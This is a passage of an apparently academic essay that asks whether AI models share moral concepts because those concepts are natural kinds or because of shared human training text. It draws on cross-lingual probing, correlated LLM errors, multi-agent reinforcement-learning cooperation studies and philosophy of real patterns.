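If many models agreed about which scenes are morally alike, whatever the setting and wording, it might be because moral concepts mark real divisions that any capable learner would find (the natural-kind explanation). Or the models might have learned the same habits of moral description from largely the same human writing (the shared-data explanation). We could start to tell these explanations apart by comparing moral concepts in languages whose speakers have different moral traditions.

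### English and Chinese in one model

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, looked for the five moral foundations in Llama-3.1, a multilingual model from Meta. They started from an English and a Chinese dictionary of moral vocabulary. The Chinese dictionary isn't a translation of the English one, and it includes concepts such as *ren* (benevolence) and filial piety. They used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to turn the dictionary words into pairs of sentences with the same opening, one with a good ending and one with a bad ending. In one pair, the narrator visits an animal shelter and either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. This produced 4,208 English samples and 11,014 Chinese ones.

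A probe then sorted the sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. Its accuracy peaked at 65.6% in English (at layer 17) and about 63% in Chinese, compared with about 10% for guessing.

For the comparison between languages, Hu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each class in each language and tested it on the other language. They defined the transfer gap as:

gap = accuracy (English probe on Chinese) − accuracy (Chinese probe on English)

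A negative gap means that the Chinese probe transferred better. A gap near zero can mean that both probes transferred well or that both transferred badly.

| Result | Classes |
|---|---|
| Both probes transferred well | Sanctity violations |
| The Chinese probe transferred better | Care (gap about −0.28), loyalty violations (−0.29), fairness virtues |
| The English probe transferred better | Sanctity virtues (0.30), authority virtues (0.22) |
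| Both probes transferred poorly | Fairness violations such as cheating, loyalty virtues, authority violations |

Hu and colleagues attribute these results to culture. They suggest that degradation provokes much the same disgust everywhere, that the Chinese concept of care is broader because it includes *ren*, and that Chinese speakers understand betrayal in terms of family and collective duty as well as broken agreements. These are conjectures, because the experiment didn't measure how broad any of the concepts are.

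One-way transfer can occur even when two languages share the same concept. Suppose one direction tracks care in both. English sentences about care score 8 and other English sentences score 0, so the English probe's cut-off is 4. In Chinese the scores are 3 and 1, so the Chinese probe's cut-off is 2. The Chinese probe then classifies every English sentence correctly, but the English probe classifies every Chinese sentence as not about care.

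Differences between the dictionaries could also explain some of the poor transfer. The Chinese data lists an official who refuses bribes under loyalty, while an English dictionary would probably list him under fairness. An English loyalty probe that doesn't classify this sentence as loyalty is scored as wrong, even though the mismatch may come only from how the dictionaries categorize it. The strong result for sanctity violations may also have a mundane explanation, since the published examples in both languages take place at a temple or another sacred site.

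Some of the directions may also represent goodness in general rather than the specific concepts they are named after. When Hu and colleagues added the care direction to the model's activations, the share of its continuations that GPT-5 judged virtuous rose from 65% to 92%. The loyalty direction, at the same strength, raised it only from 58% to 61%. When they had the model describe the directions in words, it described both fairness and authority as "justice", and loyalty as respect for autonomy.

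The main limitation is that the same multilingual model processes both languages, so it could reuse for Chinese a concept it had learned mostly from English. Gemini also wrote the test sentences in both languages. Comparing cultures would require one model trained only on Chinese writing and another trained only on English writing.

A larger study has the same difficulty. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models for moral judgments in six languages, and the judgments changed considerably with the language. On dilemmas labelled by native speakers of each language, the models scored 0.75 out of a possible 1 in English but only 0.32 in Hindi. The reasons were more alike across languages than the judgments. The best-performing model's explanations most often appealed to consequences in every language except Hindi.

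Farid and colleagues then searched the training data of another model, OLMo-2 32B, for phrases that matched its answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were part of an exact match, and most of the matching documents were in the same language as the answer. They conclude that shared moral reasoning doesn't require shared training text. This doesn't follow, because a Hindi phrase will nearly always match a Hindi document, wherever the model learned the idea. OLMo-2 learned mainly from English and may have expressed in Hindi ideas it learned from English text. The low overlap shows that the model wasn't copying passages, but the shared-data explanation doesn't require copying.

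### What models share besides the world

Separately trained models learn from overlapping collections of web text, all of it written by or for humans. Developers also train them to be helpful in similar ways. Some studies don't compare models from different developers. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, studied only models from Ai2.

The best evidence that models can agree for reasons other than the truth comes from questions they get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. Part of this may come from tempting wrong answers that would fool anybody, or from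 mistakes in the answer key, but good models still often agree when they are wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests shared web data, similar feedback training and similar architectures as causes. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

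We can estimate how many independent witnesses a group of similar models is worth. If k models' errors have an average correlation of r with one another, then:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The nine were therefore equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the equivalent number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges on a different task were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Nobody has calculated the figure for moral concepts. If the seven networks that Yu and colleagues studied were as strongly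 correlated as the nine judges, they would be equivalent to about two independent networks.

Some moral agreement between models seems to come from something they don't share with people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 scenarios from ETHICS to human annotators and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Pairs of these models reached the same verdict 91% of the time, and pairs of people 88%. People and models that judged an act wrong also chose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. The overlap in reasons, measured as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose, averaged 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and a set of models that included some smaller ones.

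*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) suggests that models have a narrow moral vocabulary. The ten values they cited most made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values. If the models had simply absorbed the range of human moral opinion, their reasons should vary about as much as people's do. A supporter of the natural-kind explanation could say that models identify the real reasons more consistently than people, but similar fine-tuning would also make their reasons more uniform.

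Some of the apparent agreement comes from the tests. Researchers who look for the moral foundations use categories and scenes that psychologists developed largely with Western participants, so they may miss concepts on which models differ. Models also seem to underestimate moral differences between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that they portray countries' moral views as more uniform and generally more liberal than international surveys do, and that multilingual models were not clearly better.

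Models may also become more alike by learning from one another's output. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different developers often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and suggests shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible causes. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, even though any two answers to the same request will be fairly similar. Under their stricter comparison, some extra similarity remained, but much of the original effect disappeared.

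Models can represent the moral foundations in similar ways and still give them different weights. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on 116 moral scenes that a representative sample of Americans had also rated, and found that the weights differed systematically between developers. Each developer's larger models were further from the American ratings than its smaller ones.

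### Human text as evidence about the world

Those who favour the natural-kind explanation can argue that even if models agree because they learn from shared text, the world shaped that text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) quotes the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who notes that people describing a hike use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because the things occur together. A model that learns which words go together therefore learns something about hiking.

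The words can even carry information that their users don't have. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of thousands of smelly substances and the words people use for them, such as "citrus" and "woody". Chemically similar molecules tended to get similar words, even though people were describing smells. A program given only a molecule's chemical properties could predict the kind of word with scores of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

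Both explanations can be true at once, as in chemistry. If two models represent chlorine and bromine as similar, that's probably because they were trained on the same kind of writing about chemistry. But chemists wrote that the two elements are similar because the elements really are similar.

The analogy with morality is weaker because experiments constrain what chemists write. A chemist who is wrong about how chlorine reacts will get unexpected results, however many colleagues share the mistake. Chemists abandoned the phlogiston theory because it conflicted with such results.

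Some of what people write about morality can be checked in a similar way. We can find out whether a punishment causes lasting injury or whether people stop trading with those who break promises. It's much less clear how to check the claim that an enslaved person's suffering matters as much as the owner's. Philosophers have proposed checking such claims through argument, the testimony of victims and the long-term success or failure of societies. Sceptics answer that these show only whether a moral view is consistent, moves people or is useful. If the sceptics are right, a moral mistake could persist in human writing for centuries, and every model trained on that writing could learn it.

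An intermediate possibility is that moral words track real features of the world, such as injuries and broken promises, but group them according to human reactions. The word "citrus" similarly depends on human noses as well as molecules, and an animal with different receptors might group the same molecules differently.

### How much agreement should change our minds

Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. For the natural-kind explanation (N) and the shared-data explanation (S):

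new odds of N = old odds of N × P(agreement if N) / P(agreement if S)

This illustration considers only two explanations, that moral concepts are natural kinds or that models agree because of shared training text, and assumes they are equally likely at first. If moral concepts are natural kinds, capable models would very probably represent them alike, perhaps with 95% probability. But models trained on much the same text would probably do so anyway, perhaps with 90% probability. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so observing agreement raises the probability of the natural-kind explanation from 50% to only 51.4%.

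Disagreement between models would have been stronger evidence than agreement. It had a 5% probability under the natural-kind explanation and a 10% probability under the shared-text explanation, so finding it would have lowered the probability of the natural-kind explanation to 33%. The existing studies therefore did test that explanation, but the agreement they found adds little support for it.

The 90% figure may be too high. If we instead use the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers, agreement raises the probability to 61%, which is a larger change but still a modest one. We also can't multiply by the ratio again for every model that agrees, because the models are not independent.

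A better observation would be much more likely under one explanation than under the other. The probabilities below are again only illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if natural kind | Probability if shared data | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on overlapping text agree | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Models trained on the writing of two societies with little contact agree | 80% | 40% | 67% |
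| Models trained on separate writings that both defend a practice still group it with cruelty | 50% | 10% | 83% |

The last observation is the least likely under either explanation, but it would be the most informative, because the agreement would go against the models' own training text. Even then, one could argue that the models had only extended a human concept of cruelty from other subjects, so researchers on both sides would have to state their probabilities before the experiment. The second observation also leaves open the possibility that the two societies agree because they are both human. Only systems that learn without human language could help rule that out.

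### What the shared structure represents

Several philosophical critiques published in 2026 accept that networks represent many things in similar ways but deny that this shows what the representations are about. Ramidi and Scharp separate three claims that Huh and colleagues tend to conflate: that networks share a structure, that the structure is accurate, and that it captures reality at its most fundamental level. The first claim doesn't establish the others. For example, dragons don't exist, but "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the corresponding words are close in Portuguese.

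Some philosophers deny that "good" and "ought" are about the world at all, and many who disagree still don't think goodness is fundamental. This is a good objection to the most ambitious version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it matters less to whether moral concepts are natural kinds, because biological species aren't fundamental either and may still be natural kinds.

They also worry that all the data comes from people on Earth. Photographs record roughly the light human eyes can see, and audio recordings capture roughly the sounds human ears can hear. A network trained on images and one trained on text could therefore agree because both learned a human view of the world. More varied data would help only partly, since people also design satellites and medical scanners and decide where to point them.

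*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises an older problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We need a reason to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it correctly represents "dog or badly lit horse". Comparing the state with a similar one in another brain doesn't help, because the other brain may respond to badly lit horses too.

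This problem is harder for moral concepts. An activation pattern that occurs with descriptions of cruelty might represent cruelty, or it might represent what people would call cruel. The two coincide in nearly all training text, so finding the same pattern even in a thousand models wouldn't show which one it represents. Landau and Keren think what a pattern represents depends partly on what it does for the system, including how later parts of the network use it. They therefore call for studies of particular tasks and of the mechanisms inside networks. For a model trained only to predict text, this approach may favour "what people would call cruel", since representing that is what improves its predictions.

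*Reality and Practice* draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that many concepts have no single defining feature, only overlapping similarities between cases. On this view, networks converge on how people use words and images at a particular time. Researchers could test this by training separate models on writing from different periods. The arrangement of moral concepts in the models should shift as moral practice changed, while the relations between chlorine, bromine and iodine should be more stable once chemists had discovered all three.

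Ramidi and Scharp propose comparisons across cultures and species, and simulated worlds whose true structure researchers know. Such a world could help separate the influence of events from that of narrators' attitudes. Researchers could simulate thousands of promises, some kept and some broken, and produce two sets of stories about the same events. In one set, the narrators would condemn every broken promise. In the other, they would condemn promises broken to friends but treat promises broken to strangers as clever bargaining. The researchers would then train a new network on each set. If both networks grouped all the broken promises together, the events would be shaping the concept. If the second network grouped promises broken to strangers with clever bargains, the narrators' attitudes would be shaping it.

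## Would systems that never saw human language form moral concepts?

The human writing that language models share could explain almost all of their agreement about morality. It couldn't explain what an agent learned only from a simple simulated world and a score for how well it did there. Suppose such an agent came to distinguish free-riding from doing one's share, and its distinction matched a language model's. This match would be unlikely under the shared-data explanation, so finding it would shift the odds in the earlier Bayesian comparison far more than agreement between language models does.

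Game theory gives some reason to expect a match for reciprocity, which was also the most promising candidate for a natural latent.

### Why reciprocity can pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give these payoffs for each player:

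| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play one another repeatedly in a version of the game with slightly different payoffs. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it did well with the many programs that would cooperate and lost little to those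 that wouldn't.

Whether reciprocity pays depends on how likely the players are to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another. A player who always cooperates with tit for tat can expect a total of:

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

A player who always defects gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round:

4 + w + w² + … = 4 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 / (1 − w) ≥ 4 + w / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3w, so w must be at least 1/3. If w is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 13. If w is 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 4.25. A player could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, but with these payoffs the threshold is the same. Axelrod proved that if neither constant defection nor alternation beats tit for tat, no other strategy does.

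This calculation doesn't depend on any assumptions about human beings, so reciprocity would have the same advantage for any learners in the same position. But constant defection is stable too. A player who tries tit for tat among permanent defectors loses a point in the first round and never regains it. The theory therefore shows that reciprocity can last once it is common, but not that it will arise. The players also start with two ready-made actions, "cooperate" and "defect", whereas a real learner has to find out what cooperating consists of.

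### Learning from apples and prey

Leibo and colleagues trained neural network agents that never saw human language. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, with points in a game as the reward. They saw only coloured pixels and had eight basic actions, such as stepping forward, turning and firing a beam. The games were sequential social dilemmas, which have incentives like those of the prisoner's dilemma but require a long series of actions to cooperate or defect.

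In a game called Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival for a while, leaving all the apples to the attacker. After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive if apples were scarce or if rivals were removed for a long time. Agents were much more peaceful when apples grew back quickly. Only apples counted towards the reward, so both the aggression and the peacefulness emerged from learning.

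In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. Every wolf near the capture earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents hunted together more when the bonus for doing so was larger. Sometimes they met first and then hunted as a pair, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more likely to defect in both games, even though future rewards are what make cooperation worthwhile in the calculation above. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking a rival brings rewards only later, so impatient agents don't learn to do it. More capable learners don't automatically become more cooperative either. Larger networks were more cooperative in Wolfpack, where coordinating a hunt is the harder skill, but more aggressive in Gathering, because there the harder skill is aiming at a rival.

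None of this shows that the agents had a concept of aggression or sharing. The researchers defined defection, which in Gathering meant frequent use of the beam. An agent that collects apples peacefully because there are plenty may hardly need to represent its rival.

### Rewards that already include fairness

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studied groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, but the cleaner misses out on apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. Agents whose only reward was their own apples did badly in both games.

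The researchers then changed the reward. If agent i has reward rᵢ in a group of N, its new reward is:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other agents. The first penalty resembles envy, since it grows when others have more, and the second resembles guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has 10 points and the other four have 6 each. The guilt penalty lowers the leader's reward by 0.05/4 × 16, or 0.2 points, and the envy penalty lowers each of the others' rewards by 5/4 × 4, or 5 points.

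Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two members of a guilty group regularly cleared the waste. But most of the group had to have this trait, because guilty agents are easy to exploit. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could keep the apples from running out by fining agents that took too many, although the fines wasted a lot of the group's reward.

The agents learned to clean and police, but the aversion to inequality was in their reward formula from the start, so they only had to learn how to reduce inequality. Hughes and colleagues also found that delaying the penalties stopped them from helping, which suggests that the penalties worked partly as an early warning of later losses. A signal with the same timing but no connection to fairness might have worked too.

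Newer studies have mostly kept this approach. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built a faster collection of these games. Agents with individual rewards stayed selfish, while those with shared or other-regarding rewards cooperated. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines two social preferences. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) looks for cooperation among agents that, unlike those of Hughes and colleagues, can't observe one another's rewards. When researchers supply the preference, the resulting cooperation is weak evidence about whether agents would arrive at fairness by themselves.

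### Learning to punish

A group can also cooperate by punishing those who break its rules. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had groups of eight agents forage for berries worth four points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating one, an agent got only one point for each further berry. Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because too much happened between eating one and the effect.

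In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour visible to the others. When one agent hit another with a beam, the target lost 35 points. The attacker normally lost 20 points, but gained 15 if the target was marked. Agents first learned to punish marked agents, and then learned to avoid the berry because eating it got them punished.

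A third condition added a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry, which gave agents more practice at punishing. They learned to avoid the poison faster, and for part of the training their groups earned more total reward, despite the reward lost to extra punishment. A later article, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), tested single agents in a room containing only one object. Agents from the third condition avoided both taboo berries and attacked marked agents, even though they had never trained in such a room.

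The researchers make clear that they supplied the taboos, the marks and the reward for punishing. The agents learned to enforce the taboos, and then to comply with them. An agent that eats the berries can't tell the harmful one from the harmless one until the poison takes effect, so the agents would presumably have learned to enforce a taboo on helping others just as readily. It would be useful to know whether their networks came to represent the two taboos differently, but the tests in the empty room measured behaviour, not activations.

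Even people may not need a concept of wrongness to punish rule-breakers. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, suggests that much enforcement happens because people feel good when they see familiar behaviour and bad when they see unfamiliar behaviour, and are friendly or unfriendly as a result. If having a norm also requires commenting on conduct in words such as "ought" and "wrong", agents without language might enforce rules without ever forming a moral concept.

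The most suggestive behavioural result comes from another study of agents cleaning a river, in which the agents learned to take turns. According to Köster and colleagues, in DeepMind's announcement of the 2022 article, human players had found the same solution, although the game allowed others, such as dividing up the territory. This convergence suggests that the situation itself may favour certain solutions, but it is only one game, and similar behaviour can come from different representations.

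### What researchers have found inside such agents

No published studies seem to have looked for representations of fairness, harm or defection in agents like these. The closest research is on coordination.

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other, and trained pairs of artificial agents on a similar task. Like the mice, successful agents waited when their partner was far away. Their networks represented information about the partner and contained units that corresponded to holding back or going ahead. Disrupting those units impaired cooperation, so the networks were using them. But the partners were always rewarded together and neither could gain by cheating, so a network could do this task perfectly without distinguishing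 fair from unfair conduct.

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, looked for patterns of activity shared by two interacting agents. These patterns appeared as the agents learned to interact, and disrupting the components behind them substantially reduced social actions. But social behaviour isn't necessarily moral, and in the mice they studied with the same method, it included attacks.

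*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis, comes closer to moral subjects. It uses networks that make decisions through concepts people can read, which revealed exploitation and resource sharing in social dilemmas. But the concepts were built into the networks, so the results don't show that agents would form them unaided.

Barfuss and colleagues note in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025) that simulations with many learning agents often require a lot of computation and are hard to interpret. This may be one reason for the gap. Probing itself should be feasible, since *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies linear probes to driving networks, including their predictions about surrounding vehicles.

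### How to run the missing experiment

Researchers would train many separate groups of agents on games like Cleanup, with no language and no reward except each agent's own food. The agents would need to recognise and remember individuals, since otherwise they couldn't return favours. The colours, the layout and the shared work should vary between games, so that no single visual cue reveals who is free-riding. Some groups might never cooperate, but they would still be useful, because an agent surrounded by cheats has good reason to predict who will cheat next.

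Researchers could use the game's records of who worked and who ate to label an event as free-riding when an agent takes food that others worked to produce without having worked itself. They would train a linear probe on the activations of an agent watching such events in some games, and test it on other games. Free-riding is partly visible in the pixels, so the probe should do better than one trained on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. It should also work when the free-riding does not harm the watching agent. Otherwise, it may be detecting only what is bad for that agent, much as a moral direction in a language model may be only a valence direction.

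The next step is to compare the agent's concept with a language model's. Researchers would describe every event in neutral words, such as "A ate six apples that grew after B and C cleared the waste", and record the language model's activations. Write gᵢ for the agent's activation during event i and hᵢ for the language model's activation for its description. Using some of the games, they would find the grid of weights W that brings Wgᵢ as close as possible to hᵢ on average. For an event with activation g in a game they had set aside, they would then calculate:

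score = v · (Wg)

Here v is the language model's direction for unfairness, taken from ordinary stories about people rather than from descriptions of the games. If the two concepts match, free-riding should score higher than other events.

For a baseline, researchers would repeat the whole procedure with shuffled descriptions. A complete shuffle would be too easy to beat, as with the moral scenes discussed earlier. They should instead shuffle descriptions only among events that match in number of agents, amount of food and loss to the watching agent, so that the main remaining difference is who did the work. If 12 of 999 of these restricted shuffles separated free-riding from other events at least as well as the real pairing, the p-value would be (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013.

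Finally, the researchers would test whether the agents use the probe's direction. They would steer the agents along it and check whether the agents then withhold help from partners who have done their share. A failure at any step would be hard to interpret, because the games might be too simple or the training too short. Success would be good evidence that a concept close to unfairness doesn't depend on human text.

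### Chosen games, helpless victims and unfair bargains

People would still choose the games, and a designer who fills a world with chances to reciprocate has already built in much of the result. Such games are not rare among the possible ones, however. The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs, which can be ranked in 24 orders, and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection in 12 of them. Only one of these 12 is the prisoner's dilemma, but five can meet the definition of a social dilemma that Leibo and colleagues use. In these five, mutual cooperation also beats being exploited, and players have a reason to defect, either to exploit a cooperator or to avoid being exploited. Nobody knows how often each ranking occurs in real life. Researchers could reduce their influence by generating the rules at random and reporting the results for every game.

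Cooperation is also only part of morality, unless the theory of morality-as-cooperation is right. Most people think it wrong to torture an animal that can never return a favour or take revenge. Reciprocity gives no reason to spare it, and a self-interested agent would have little use for representing its suffering. Researchers could test for this by adding creatures to the environment that can be injured but can't affect anyone else's reward. If agents represented harm to one another but not to these creatures, their concept would be closer to "dangerous to provoke" than to "harmful".

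Stable arrangements can also be unjust. In the repeated game above, suppose that one player always cooperates while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. The first player averages 1.5 points a round and the second averages 3.5. Suppose also that if either player departs from this pattern, both defect forever and get 1 point each a round. The exploited player has the most to gain from departing in a round when both are due to cooperate. Continuing is then worth 3 / (1 − w²) and defecting is worth 4 + w / (1 − w), so continuing is better if w is above about 0.77. The other player has even less reason to depart. Frequent meetings can therefore sustain exploitation as well as fair exchange. Agents that learned in such a group might come to treat the exploited player's refusal to continue as the violation.

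### A patchwork of local conventions

Joel Leibo, a co-author of the Gathering, Cleanup and berry studies, doesn't expect moral views to converge on a single truth. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), he and his colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt, a metaphor from the philosopher Richard Rorty. They argue that moral disagreements often come from different interests, histories and ways of life, and that better reasoning wouldn't resolve these disagreements. In their view, morality is a contingent human construction that helps people live together, rather than a reflection of a deeper reality. For example, legislators who disagree about most things can still pass laws because they follow the same procedures.

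They also borrow a distinction from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who applies "thick" and "thin" to whole moralities instead of single concepts. A thick morality is a community's detailed system of virtues, duties and practices. A thin one consists of abstract principles, such as preventing harm, that are supposed to apply everywhere. Leibo and his colleagues think that anyone who tries to write down a thin morality always brings in assumptions from a particular thick one. If so, a direction for fairness that many language models share might reflect one tradition's idea of fairness.

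Their main evidence is that deep moral disagreement has persisted despite intellectual progress. This counts against people converging on a single view of goodness as a whole, but less against shared moral concepts, since people can share concepts and weigh them differently. Their account also relies on things they expect to find in any society, including norms, sanctions and free-riders. The concept of a free-rider could be a natural abstraction even if societies have different rules for dealing with free-riders.

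The language-free experiment could test how much of the patchwork comes from local convention. Researchers could train 50 groups of networks on a game that allows several stable conventions, such as taking turns or dividing up territory, and include some groups whose convention permits certain agents to eat without working. If local convention explains all of the patchwork, each group's networks should cluster together only the acts that their own convention forbids. If networks from every group also shared a representation of taking without contributing, even where the convention allows it, local convention would not explain that concept.

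## If a moral concept helps prediction, does it track something real?

If an agent in a simulated orchard learned to recognise free-riders, it would probably be because this helped it predict what the others would do. Language models likewise learn distinctions that help them predict text. This suggests an argument that moral concepts are about something real:

1. A learner keeps a concept because the concept improves its predictions.
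2. A concept that improves predictions usually marks a real pattern.
3. So if a learner keeps a moral concept, the concept probably marks a real pattern.

The first premise is roughly right, though a probe can also find distinctions that a network never uses. The second premise is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as a real pattern and where the pattern is.

### Real patterns and compression

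In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. For example, listing every dot in an image of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. But if the image has ten rows in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, apart from a few errors, we can state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to specify any dot's position, so nine exceptions take only 90 bits.

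Noise weakens a pattern gradually. In an illustration by Tyler Millhouse, reproduced by Geometry Matters, six 65-kilobyte images contain increasing amounts of noise. A computer can compress the cleanest to 1 kilobyte and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 kilobytes, but it can't compress the noisiest.

Better prediction allows better compression, because a word with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to encode. Suppose that a model without a concept of cruelty gives "heartless" a probability of 1/64 after a story about neglect, and a model with the concept gives it 1/8. With the concept, the word takes 3 bits to encode instead of 6. If the concept saves more bits over millions of stories than it takes to describe the concept itself, it marks a real pattern by Dennett's standard.

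A moral concept that helps a language model predict text tracks a pattern in that text. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* applies Dennett's idea of real patterns to people and concludes that our everyday picture of the world represents structure in our sensory data. By analogy, a language model's concepts represent structure in its training text. That structure could come from the events people describe or from their attitudes to those events.

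One set of data can contain many patterns with different causes. *Is any pattern nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) gives the example of sea level, which is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed. Tides and currents add smaller patterns. Similarly, writing about slavery contains some patterns that come from how enslaved people lived and others from what the writers thought of slavery.

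McAllister argues that no criterion can separate real patterns from spurious ones, so if any pattern in the data is real, all of them are. In that case, it is true but trivial that a moral concept that helps prediction tracks something real. To learn anything from this, we need to know what causes the pattern the concept tracks.

### Grue

A concept can also fit all past data and still be a poor guide to new cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and was examined before 2030, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two concepts fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after 2030.

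Whether "green" seems simpler than "grue" depends on the language we start with. Let "bleen" be the same as "grue" with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up with these words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise". Dennett's standard has a similar weakness, since the length of a description also depends on the language. McAllister notes that Dennett also wanted real patterns to be projectable, meaning that they carry over to new cases, but grue raises the question of how we could tell in advance which patterns will.

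Goodman's answer was to prefer entrenched words, which people have already used in many predictions. This favours "green", but it doesn't help much with moral concepts, because entrenchment is a record of human habit and we want to know whether our moral vocabulary reflects more than that.

Moral concepts can have rivals that fit the same evidence, as green has grue. Suppose that writers call an act cruel when it causes needless suffering, but have only ever written about creatures whose suffering they recognise. The concepts "causes needless suffering" and "causes needless suffering that people recognise" then fit the training text equally well, but they differ on whether it is cruel to needlessly hurt a newly discovered animal that shows pain in a way people don't recognise. A model's success on existing text doesn't show which concept it learned, so researchers would need to test it on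 cases like this one.

### What people say, what they do and what happens to them

A moral concept could help predict three different things. If an employer withholds wages, for example, the concept of wrongness might help predict that people will condemn the employer, that workers will quit, or that the workers' families will suffer and the firm will eventually fail.

A language model learns from text, so its training most strongly rewards predicting what people say, including what they call wrong. The model learns about behaviour and consequences only to the extent that people write about them.

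A concept can help with prediction even if it refers to nothing. A model trained on the records of seventeenth-century witch trials would predict accusations, confessions and sentences better if it had a concept of a witch. The concept would even help it predict events outside the courtroom, since neighbours shunned people they took for witches and courts had some of them killed. But no one made cattle sick by magic. The concept helps predict these events because people believed in witches and acted on that belief.

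If people strike over pay they consider unjust, the concept of injustice will help predict strikes whether or not there are facts about justice. To tell whether the concept tracks something real, we need to know whether moral facts explain anything that moral beliefs don't.

### Harman's challenge and Sturgeon's reply

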